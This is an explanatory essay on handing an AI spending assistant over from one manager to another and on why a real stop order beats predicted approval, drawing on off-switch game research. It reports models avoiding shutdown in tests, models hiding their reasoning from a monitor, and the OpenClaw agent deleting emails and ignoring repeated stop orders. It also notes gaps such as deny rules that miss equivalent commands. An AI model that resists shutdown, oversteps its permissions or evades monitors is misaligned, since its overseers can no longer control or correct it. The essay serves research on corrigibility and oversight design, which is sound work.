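A handover in 1985 shows what can go wrong. Donald Devine ran the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. On the last day of his four-year term, he delegated all his functions to a new post of executive assistant. The next day Loretta Cornelius, his deputy and now the acting director, appointed him to that post. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that the delegation was not legally appropriate, because an agency head could not hand over every function and Devine had kept his powers beyond the term the law allowed (GAO, 1985). GAO could not tell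 whether Cornelius knew about the delegation while Devine held the post.

An assistant that kept applying its whole model of Mara would have a similar effect, though she never intended it. Her judgment would still shape the department's spending after her authority had ended, and Ivo might not know.

### Three designs

The developers could start afresh, so that the assistant predicts nothing until it has Ivo's own answers. This keeps Mara's views from influencing his decisions. But it also discards the model's information about the work. Ivo would face 200 requests a day in the weeks when he knows least about the job, so he might approve many of the early ones by reflex. This design makes most sense for a small number of high-stakes decisions.

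They could instead keep Mara's model until Ivo corrects it. Staff would notice no disruption, and he could take up each subject when he was ready. But he can correct only the errors he finds, and he never sees most of the payments.

A compromise is to treat Mara's record as a starting guess that Ivo's answers gradually outweigh. For a category of requests, let m be the share that Mara approved and k the number of answers her record counts as. If Ivo has answered n requests and approved a of them, the estimated chance that he approves the next one is

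(k × m + a) / (k + n)

Suppose Mara approved 90% of requests in a category and her record counts as 10 answers, 9 approvals and 1 refusal. If Ivo refuses the first five requests he sees, the assistant's estimate of his approval rate falls to 9/15, or 60%. If her record counts as 100 answers, the estimate falls only to 90/105, or about 86%. If the assistant pays whenever the estimate is at least 80%, it stops after two refusals in the first case and after 13 in the second.

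| Design | Before Ivo answers | After he refuses five of five | After he approves five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh, adding one to each count | 50% | 14% | 86% |
| Keep Mara's model until he states a correction | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Her record counts as 10 answers | 90% | 60% | 93% |
| Her record counts as 100 answers | 90% | 86% | 90% |

It would be a mistake to set k to the number of answers Mara gave. Three thousand answers show very precisely what she would do, but they don't show how similar Ivo is to her. What matters is how much people in such posts differ. If successors' approval rates typically differ from their predecessors' by s (a standard deviation), a common statistical model gives

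k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

With m at 90%, Mara's record is worth about 10 answers if successors typically differ by nine percentage points, about 99 if they differ by three, and little more than one if they differ by 20. An employer with several department heads could estimate s by asking them all about the same old requests. The result will probably vary by category, since managers are likely to agree more about repairs than about conferences.

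This calculation treats each category separately, so Ivo's answers about travel don't help predict his answers about software. With 50 categories, getting five answers in each would require 250 in total. Methods that also learn from other people can start with far fewer.

### How few answers a new person needs

Developers of chatbots have a similar problem with each new user. They use reward models, which score possible replies by how much people would like them, and a personalized reward model gives a different score for each person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, calculate person i's score for a reply y to a prompt x as

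r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

The functions φ are the same for everyone. One might measure how formal a reply is, and another how concise. The weights λ show how much each quality matters to one person. Developers learn the functions from many people's choices between pairs of replies, so for a new person they only need to estimate the weights. For spending requests, the functions might measure urgency, price and paperwork, and Ivo would weight them differently from Mara.

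Shenfeld and colleagues fit the weights with 10 to 20 questions. They tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices to set the weights and 15 more as a test. The volunteers preferred personalized replies to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). In a separate test, 15 questions selected as the most informative worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

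*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same structure, and *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it again alongside a second method, which learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new person with only a few answers. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two replies a new person preferred, so guessing would score 50%. PRISM is a collection of opinions about chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

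| Test | Answers from each new person | Personalized | Same model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, simulated users | 9 | 93–96% | 86–93% |
| Bose and colleagues, people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 66–67% | 60–64% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | About 4 | 71% | 61% |
| LoRe as retested by Cai and colleagues, PRISM | A few | 63% | 64% |
| Cai and colleagues' own method, PRISM | A few | 65% | 64% |
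| Cai and colleagues' own method, Reddit summaries | 50 | 70% | 68% |

The method that gained ten points on PRISM in the original study gained nothing in the retest, so a single large gain from four answers is weak evidence. Another method, *P-GenRM* (2026), predicted 60% of choices correctly with one example per person, 65% with two and 73% with three, but a fourth example didn't help.

All these methods assume that the new person resembles the people in the training data, or at least that some mixture of the shared functions describes the new person's preferences. Bose and colleagues' simulated users met this assumption by design, because each was a mixture of ten existing reward models. This probably explains much of the high accuracy. If Ivo cares about how suppliers treat their workers and nobody in the training data did, no choice of weights will capture that preference.

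Cai and colleagues report that accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users was about 38%. Some of these people may have unusual tastes, but chance could also explain the low figure. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test questions, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

A more basic problem for Mara's developers is that their training population is one person. To use these methods, they would need answers from many department heads, preferably about the same requests. Shenfeld and colleagues relied heavily on simulated users because, they note, most available datasets lack this overlap.

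Giving a language model Ivo's answers to read may not be enough either. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to read a person's past choices before predicting the next one. They then swapped the preferred and rejected replies, so that the choices described someone with the opposite tastes. After the swap, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models seemed to use the subject matter of the examples more than the person's preferences. Their alternative method uses each choice to adjust a small set of weights for that person, and 78% of its previously correct predictions changed after the swap. The tests used small models and simulated users, but Mara's developers could easily do the same by reversing Ivo's answers and checking whether the predictions reverse too.

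### Ratification by default

Even a good method needs the new overseer's real answers, and after a handover the assistant can easily mistake something else for them. Suppose it receives 100 travel requests in Ivo's first month and pays 90 of them, still following its model of Mara. Ivo would have refused 40% of those 90. He happens to look at five of the payments and objects to two.

If the software counts the 88 payments he didn't object to as approvals, it records him as approving 98% of travel requests, a higher rate than Mara's. Adding her record, which counts as 10 answers, brings the estimate to 97/100, or 97%. If the software had counted only the five payments he looked at, the estimate would have been 12/15, or 80%, much closer to his true rate of 60%. He also never saw the ten requests the assistant refused, so he couldn't object to any refusals he disagreed with.

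Ivo sees only results filtered through the system's model of Mara. When he doesn't object, the developers take his silence as consent and cite it as evidence that the model suits him. *PerSPL* (2026) describes a personalized reward model that also trains on its own guesses about a user's preferences, because real answers are scarce, but it does so deliberately, so its developers know which labels are guesses.

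Courts require more than an official's silence to validate an earlier decision made without authority. A close parallel is *Advanced Disposal Services East, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*. The board, which supervises union elections in the United States, had appointed a regional director when it had too few valid members to act. A properly constituted board later ratified the appointment, and the director ratified his own earlier actions. The court required the person ratifying to still have authority over the decision, know about it fully, and make a "detached and considered" judgment instead of rubber-stamping it.

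By that standard, Ivo has ratified almost nothing. He has the authority, but he doesn't know that a model of Mara chose the payments, and he has considered only five of them. In *Wille v. Lutnick*, Judge Richardson (2025) accepted a much more careful ratification of a rule that keeps people 50 yards from Hawaii's spinner dolphins. A senior official had declared that he evaluated the rule independently and judged it still necessary.

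Still, the legal test is easier to pass than it sounds. In the labor case, the director affirmed "any and all actions" from the period without going through them, and the court accepted that. In *Ratification of Rules as Retroactive Rulemaking*, the lawyer Michael Poon (2023) objects that ratification can prevent courts from ever reviewing the original defect. If Ivo says only that he is generally happy with the assistant's work, that could likewise end the search for errors.

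If Ivo comes to share Mara's standards, his agreement may well be real, since new managers often absorb the customs of an office. But a colleague who explained a custom could tell him that it was Mara's idea and why she started it, whereas in a list of payments, her choices look like the normal way of doing things. The developers also can't tell whether he reached those standards independently or picked them up from the system, unless they asked him before he saw its results.

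### Asking Ivo before showing him anything

Ivo's first days are therefore the best time to learn his own view. The developers could give him 60 old requests, ten a day, with the full files but without Mara's decisions or the model's predictions. They would choose 40 at random from everything she received, including requests she refused. If he agrees with her on 34 of those, or 85%, his overall rate of agreement with her is probably between 71% and 93%. The other 20 could be chosen to be informative, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' method. The model would learn faster from those, but only the random ones show how often Ivo agrees with Mara overall.

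Ivo may see some of the 60 differently once he knows the job, so the developers should repeat a few of them after two or three months.

Ivo should read an account of the old model only after he answers the blind questions, because it could influence his answers. For each category, the account would list what the assistant approves, how many real answers from Mara support that, when she last gave one, and which rules come from somebody else. It should also show where his blind answers differ from hers. If a language model writes the account, the developers need to test the account on old requests, since a neat summary can leave out exceptions that affect decisions.

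Inherited permissions should also expire unless Ivo renews them. With 20 categories, five could expire each week for four weeks, so that he doesn't face them all at once and renew them by reflex. Before each renewal, he would see the relevant part of the account and his own blind answers. When a permission expires, the requests it covered go to him.

Expiry creates extra work and interruptions that the law's preference for continuity avoids. But human delegates can notice that a new manager wants something different and ask, while the assistant will do so only if its developers built it to. If renewing everything would take too much of Ivo's time, he could start with the expensive payments and let small, reversible ones run for a few months with random checks.

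### Two overseers at once

Mara and Ivo may overlap for two weeks, or the employer may split the post between them. In either case, the developers shouldn't train one model on both sets of answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who prefers formal replies and another who prefers casual ones. A shared model averages the two and scores both styles about equally, which satisfies neither user. If Mara always approves business-class flights and Ivo never does, a combined model predicts a 50% chance of approval, which is wrong for both of them.

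The assistant needs a separate model for each person and a rule from the employer about who decides what. The employer could divide the work by category, or set an exact time for authority to pass from Mara to Ivo. If a payment needs approval from both, the assistant has to predict both answers. When each has a 90% chance of approving, the chance that both would approve is between 80% and 90%, depending on how often they refuse the same requests.

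A handover is harder when the old and new overseers disagree about who is in charge. In the Devine case, the agency's lawyer argued that Devine and Cornelius shared the director's powers, with Devine as her subordinate. The lawyer's test was whether Cornelius's right to control Devine's conduct was "unambiguous and assertable". GAO accepted the test but was less confident that the arrangement passed it, partly because Devine's job description didn't mention the delegation.

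The same test would suit an AI system. For every category, one named person should be able to overrule the assistant, and everyone involved should know who it is. Until the employer settles a dispute over who that is, the assistant could pay only what both claimants have actually approved, because an assistant free to choose between them could always pick the more lenient one. Either claimant could then hold up payments, so the employer needs to name somebody to handle urgent ones.

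### The departing overseer's privacy

A detailed model of Mara may reveal things she never chose to tell anyone, such as that she is stricter on Friday afternoons or more lenient with certain colleagues. Notes about her could mention an illness, or the director who threatened her. Anyone with access could also query the model about cases she never saw, and a manager might use the answers to judge her past work or to claim her support for a decision.

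The employer has a strong claim to Mara's actual decisions, which she made on its behalf. According to the Public Service Commission, New Zealand's law on access to official information treats records held by an outside delegate as if the department held them. But a prediction of what Mara would have said about a new request isn't a record of anything she did. Ivo can have her decisions, the office's rules and the approval rate for each category without being able to question a simulation of his predecessor. Even approval rates can expose her in a category with only one or two decisions, so the developers should merge the smallest categories.

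Her influence on the estimates fades as Ivo answers more questions. If her record counts as 10 answers in a category, its share of the total falls to 10% once he has given 90. The developers could then delete what remains of her personal model. This is simplest in designs like Bose and colleagues', where each person has separate weights and the scoring functions are shared. Those functions may still reflect her answers, though. Deletion is much harder if the developers kept training her model on Ivo's answers.

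Auditors might need the old model to work out why the assistant made a suspicious payment last year. The employer could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period, put somebody other than Ivo in control of it, and open it only for a specific investigation. Mara should know before she leaves that the copy exists, who can open it and when it will be deleted.

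## Why an actual withdrawal of permission overrides predicted approval

Mara's permissions lapse when Ivo takes over, but she can also withdraw one while she still runs the department. Suppose she tells the assistant to stop approving equipment purchases. Its overseer model, trained on years of her approvals, gives a 99% chance that she would approve the next one. The assistant should stop anyway, for these reasons:

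1. It may spend Mara's budget only with her permission.
2. She gives and withdraws permission by telling the assistant, not by being likely to.
3. The overseer model's output is only evidence about what she would say if somebody asked her.
4. She has now said stop.

If all four are true, the assistant has no permission to buy equipment, however high the predicted approval. The prediction estimates the answer Mara would give, so it is useful only until she answers. The model can still help with other questions, such as whether she meant to include printer ink, and the assistant can hold those purchases until she replies.

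Common practice treats a person's words as decisive when she withdraws consent. Volunteers in medical research can leave a study at any time without giving a reason. After one leaves, a researcher may not take another blood sample on the grounds that the volunteer probably still wants to take part. Some philosophers regard consent as a state of mind that words only report. On their view, if Mara said stop by a slip of the tongue, her consent would continue. Even if they are right, the assistant can't observe her state of mind.

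The law on human agents is similar. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after promising not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The principal may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the agent's authority still ends. The main exceptions are powers that protect somebody else's interest, such as a lender's power to sell collateral, and the assistant has no such interest in buying equipment. A supplier who hasn't heard about the revocation may still be able to hold the employer to an order, so Mara should tell regular suppliers too.

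A safety argument supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on what consent is. Suppose the assistant continued after Mara said stop whenever its model predicted that she probably approved. This would work well while the model was accurate, but then she would seldom need to say stop. She needs the order most when the assistant is doing something she objects to and the model fails to predict her objection. An outdated model can still assign a high probability to her approval, so the rule would fail in those cases.

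### Treating the order as evidence

A designer might hope that the order itself would change the prediction enough. Suppose Mara says stop by mistake 2% of the time when she approves of a purchase, and says it 95% of the time when she doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(she approves | she says stop) = (0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.68

The model still gives a 68% chance that she approves, so an assistant that pays whenever approval is more likely than not would keep paying.

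Weighing the stakes helps only up to a point. Suppose a purchase Mara wants is worth $10 to her and one she doesn't want costs her $50.

| Predicted approval before the order | After the order | Average gain from paying anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | −$40 |
| 99% | 68% | −$9 |
| 99.7% | 86% | +$2 |
| 99.9% | 95% | +$7 |

The third row uses the assistant's confidence about spoken quotes after 300 approvals and no refusals. At that confidence, it would ignore her even though a wrong payment loses five times as much as a right one gains.

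The 2% figure is probably far too high for an order that Mara gives unprompted. At 200 requests a day, it would mean about four mistaken orders daily. If she makes this mistake only once in 10,000 requests, the 68% falls to about 1%, and the assistant stops. But she has hardly ever told it to stop, so the developers have almost no data for estimating the rate, and whether the assistant obeyed her would depend on their guess. She could also repeat the order. If her mistakes were independent, a second order would reduce the 68% to 4%, but she would not be in control of the budget if she had to say stop twice.

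### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give a machine a reason of its own to accept being stopped. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U. Its incentive to wait is

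Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A rational human would block the action whenever it was harmful, so waiting is worth 9, and Δ is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

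The robot waits because the human's decision tells it something about U. That reason weakens as it becomes surer of U. If it is certain, waiting is best only if the human never makes a mistake. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the condition for waiting is

(|μ| / σ²) × P(C) < E[π′(U)]

P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as the action gets better, so a high average means that the human's decisions closely follow their interests. The robot therefore defers when it is unsure and the human is competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

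With Mara's error rates and the stakes in the table, waiting for her is no longer worthwhile once the assistant is more than about 99.6% sure that she approves. More training data usually makes an overseer model more confident, so on this account a better-trained assistant has less reason to defer. Designers could make the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the value it can provide, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

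Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a machine that is closer to an overseer model, because it learns the human's utility from past choices. They also find that the machine must be uncertain about that utility to leave the off switch alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this kind of game with a separate variable for the human's shutdown command, which the human sends along with the preferences. This at least lets the model represent an order as something other than another preference.

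### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, the utility to the human of the robot's proposed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, use them to learn about U and then decide for itself. The record of past answers used to train an overseer model is one such source.

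Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, turned this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the assistant knows that Mara has one of three equally likely standards for equipment. Buying by the right standard is worth 10, and buying by a wrong one is worth 0. If she stops the assistant and does the buying herself, the result is worth 7, because she knows her standard but works more slowly. The assistant's best guess is worth only 3.3 on average, so it accepts the stop. But if it could read another year of her old decisions and become 95% sure of her standard, buying would be worth 9.5 on average. A stop now would prevent that, so the assistant has a reason to avoid being stopped even before it has learned anything more.

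If Mara's standard has just changed, the old decisions will make the assistant surer of the wrong answer. Designing it to believe that it can't learn her standard from what she does would not help, because her order to stop is also something she does. The assistant would learn nothing from the order and would lose its reason to obey.

An AI may also be uncertain about the wrong question. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, and is unsure about the color but not about whether to make paperclips. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an uncertain agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn a person's actual preferences.

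### A fault in the machine's objective

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in a machine's objective can make it disobey. In one example, a safe path gives the human a payoff of 1, and a risky path gives 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the machine read the risky payoff as 2 + 52θ. The risky path then looks better to the machine for either value of θ, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice, and neither can an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the machine has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 per game, while the highest possible payoff is 2.

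Carey then hard-codes the machine to shut down when told to. The human tells it to take the safe path and shuts it down if it doesn't. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The fix fails if a faulty machine can reach the same payoff by a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it.

Changing the rewards didn't solve this. A large reward for shutting down made machines without the error shut down too. Carey also tried giving the machine the same reward for shutting down as it would have received for continuing. This worked when avoiding the off switch slightly reduced the machine's reward, but failed when avoiding it brought even a tiny gain. He concludes that obeying a stop should depend on one small, verified component working, rather than on every assumption about the human's values being right.

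A stale overseer model is a fault of this kind. The assistant's objective is to do what Mara would approve, but its model of her predicts this incorrectly, and the assistant can't detect the error by consulting that same model. Her order withdrawing permission has to work even when the model is wrong.

### Agents that stop without being unsure

Recent proposals try to make obedience independent of uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. Deference has so much weight that no gain from the task can outweigh losing it. If the agent learns these goals imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays below a limit proportional to the errors.

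In the single-step version, the agent always waits for the human when it can. Taken literally, this would send Mara all 200 requests a day, so her developers would need to count checking for stop orders as waiting. Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent. An agent can obey every order and still do harm if the human fails to stop it when they should, as a tired overseer who approves by reflex might.

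*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes an agent's goal so that it no longer gains by resisting updates, including orders to stop. One reason Hudson gives is that people's goals change over time. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct path has a 50% chance of triggering a stop signal, and a detour that reduces the reward by 1 leads to a button that disables the signal. If the agent takes the direct path and obeys the signal, its expected reward is 5. It can get 9 by pressing the button, or 10 by taking the direct path and ignoring the signal.

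Hudson's new reward for an action is

value of the action if the agent could refuse all updates at no cost + δ if it accepts them

where δ is a small bonus. The direct path now earns 10 + δ if the agent accepts stops, and the detour earns at most 9 + δ. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and stops if told to. This works for nearly any goal, including a mistaken one, so the agent doesn't have to be trying to serve the human in the first place. It does require that blocking the signal always cost the agent something. In simple grid worlds, the method produced the intended behavior, and a version in the prompt sharply reduced how often language models hid their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

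In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that researchers have overstated how hard it is to build agents that accept a stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once asked to drop it, would rather drop it. An AI system could likewise prefer to finish its work in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks. Thorstad suggests it might do so because a request to stop is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and because a system that cares about respecting people's wishes would rather not defy the request. A very confident model of the overseer could still outweigh the evidence of harm. A preference for stopping when asked would not have that weakness, as long as the system doesn't replace the request with its own prediction of what the person really wants.

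Thorstad also describes tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 avoided it 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models always complied when they also knew that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for problems.

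Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because no task involved serious harm and the most persistent resistance came from one model. For everyday use, the tests suggest that clear wording makes a large difference but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Mistaken orders

By the figures that gave 68%, about two in three of Mara's stop orders would be mistakes. This is a weaker reason for the assistant to use its own judgment than it seems, because the calculation assumes that the 99% is right, and an order to stop is one of the few signs that it may not be. A mistaken stop order is also easy to correct. The assistant can stop, tell Mara which purchases it is holding, mention that she has usually approved them, and ask whether she meant to stop all of them. It can resume as soon as she says so.

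The assistant may also know something that Mara doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a machine with private information can do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same result. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for.

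| Code | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the older system | +3 | −1 |
| Written for the newer system | −5 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code only on the newer system, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running the older code without asking. But if it tells the person which code it has, the person can run it only when it fits, and the average rises to 2. Mara's assistant should also tell her what it knows, for example that canceling an order now will cost a deposit. Garber and colleagues warn that partial communication can reduce an assistant's incentive to defer, so her developers shouldn't expect a brief message to settle every case. If Mara still says stop after hearing the facts, the assistant should stop.

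### Impostors, unfinished work and promises to oneself

Somebody could pretend to be Mara and send a false order to stop buying. To judge whether an order is hers, the assistant should consider evidence such as the account it came from. It should not consider how likely she was to approve the purchases, because an outdated model of her would make every change of mind look like a forgery. If the order comes from an unfamiliar phone, the assistant can pause purchases and contact her through a number already on file. A disgruntled employee could use false orders to hold up the department's work, so if Mara can't be reached, her deputy should decide whether the pause continues.

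Some work is dangerous to leave half done. If the assistant has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, halting at once could leave the money in neither. Mara and her developers should decide in advance what stopping means for each kind of task, because an assistant that decided after hearing the order could call almost anything unfinished and keep going. For a transfer, stopping might mean completing the current payment within a minute and starting no others. For a software update, it might mean restoring the old version. For the car carrying the toddler, it should mean pulling over somewhere safe, and the parents, not the car, should decide who can give it orders.

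An overseer may tell the system in advance to ignore a later stop, as people do in self-binding directives for mental illness. This case is harder because two actual instructions conflict, so putting actual instructions ahead of predictions doesn't settle it. The assistant should stop and let someone authorized by the overseer or employer decide whether the earlier instruction applies. An advance instruction to refuse a later request causes less trouble. If Mara tells the assistant not to buy anything from her brother's company for six months, even if she asks, the assistant can refuse when she asks, and she can still have somebody else make the purchase.

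### Why stopping is easier than starting

The assistant needs permission to buy a laptop but not to refrain from buying one. If it stops without good reason, or because someone forged an instruction to stop, Mara can usually place the order the next day. A forged permission is more dangerous because it can empty the budget, and money paid to a dishonest supplier may never come back.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode makes the same distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, a general order such as "don't push" blocks matching actions, but a general approval such as "you can force-push" isn't enough to allow one. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

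The difference depends on inaction being fairly safe. Ordering a system to stop paying for a hospital's oxygen supply could kill somebody, so a person needs to be ready to take over the payments before anyone gives that order.

### Written rules at Anthropic

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. One aim is for Claude not to undermine people with proper authority when they act as a check on AI, such as by telling Claude to stop an action. This applies even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. While AI training remains unreliable, this aim generally takes priority over Claude's other ethical principles, but it doesn't require Claude to do whatever an individual user says.

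Nayebi's ranking is strict, but Claude still weighs these priorities against each other. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not produce the behavior they describe. A company that wants a guarantee therefore needs something besides the model's character.

In Claude Code, a boundary such as "wait until I review before deploying" stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if Claude concludes that the review has taken place. An overseer model needs the same rule, so that predicted approval never restores a permission the overseer has withdrawn.

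But Claude Code doesn't store these boundaries as rules. The classifier finds them by rereading the conversation before each action it reviews. When a conversation gets too long, the software summarizes older messages (compaction), and the boundary can disappear. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. Deny rules match commands as written, so a rule that blocks one command may miss another that does the same thing.

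### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was sorting her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then gave it her real one. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

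The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 PM what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued to run commands, with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended its processes.

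Yue's explanation, compaction, can explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after her orders to stop, which were new messages. Either the agent didn't read them between commands, or it read them and continued. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later told her "I violated it. You're right to be upset" and promised that it wouldn't happen again. This doesn't settle the matter, because a language model can produce such an apology whether or not it had the instruction when it acted.

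Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune (2026). She had trusted the agent with a large inbox because it had behaved well for weeks on a small one, but the small inbox never triggered the failure. The incident shows that a clear instruction and three clear orders can all fail in software that lacks a reliable way to keep and enforce them. It doesn't show how overseer models behave, because OpenClaw wasn't acting on a learned prediction of her approval.

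### Building a stop that works

Mara's order needs a permanent record outside the conversation. VelvetShark's guide to OpenClaw's memory attributes Yue's problem to an instruction that existed only in the chat, not in a file. Adding the order to the overseer model's training data wouldn't be enough either. With 300 approvals and one refusal, the estimate used earlier for spoken quotes falls only from 99.7% to 99.3%. The developers should instead keep a list of withdrawn permissions that the assistant can read but not edit. Each entry would record who gave the order, when, what it covers and who may lift it. If Mara leaves, her entries stay in force until Ivo lifts them.

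The software has to check this list immediately before each action. If the assistant approves a laptop purchase at 9:58 and the payment is due to go out at 10:05, an instruction to stop given at 10:00 should still prevent the payment. Claude Code handles a version of this problem when a user changes the permission mode while the classifier is checking an action. It discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have sent the action to the classifier, then asks the user or blocks the action. Claude Code also blocks an action when Anthropic's server is reviewing actions and returns no verdict on that one. Mara's assistant should likewise pay nothing if it can't reach the list.

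An order must also reach any agents that the assistant has started. When the main agent in Claude Code delegates part of a task to a helper, called a subagent, Claude Code applies the same rules to each of the subagent's actions as to the main agent's own.

Finally, Mara needs a way to stop the assistant that doesn't depend on the model. Her bank or the employer's payment system could give her a button that cancels the assistant's access to the money. The button should work from her phone, and the assistant should be unable to restore its own access. This is Carey's small verified component, and it fails if the assistant can find another way to pay, such as a company card saved on a supplier's website. Claude Code's classifier blocks some attempts to get around restrictions by default, including sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface, which it treats as an agent changing its own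 permissions.

The developers should test the button during ordinary work and count how many actions the assistant takes after Mara presses it. An agent that runs a command every five seconds would run about 24 commands in the two minutes between Yue's first and last orders to stop.
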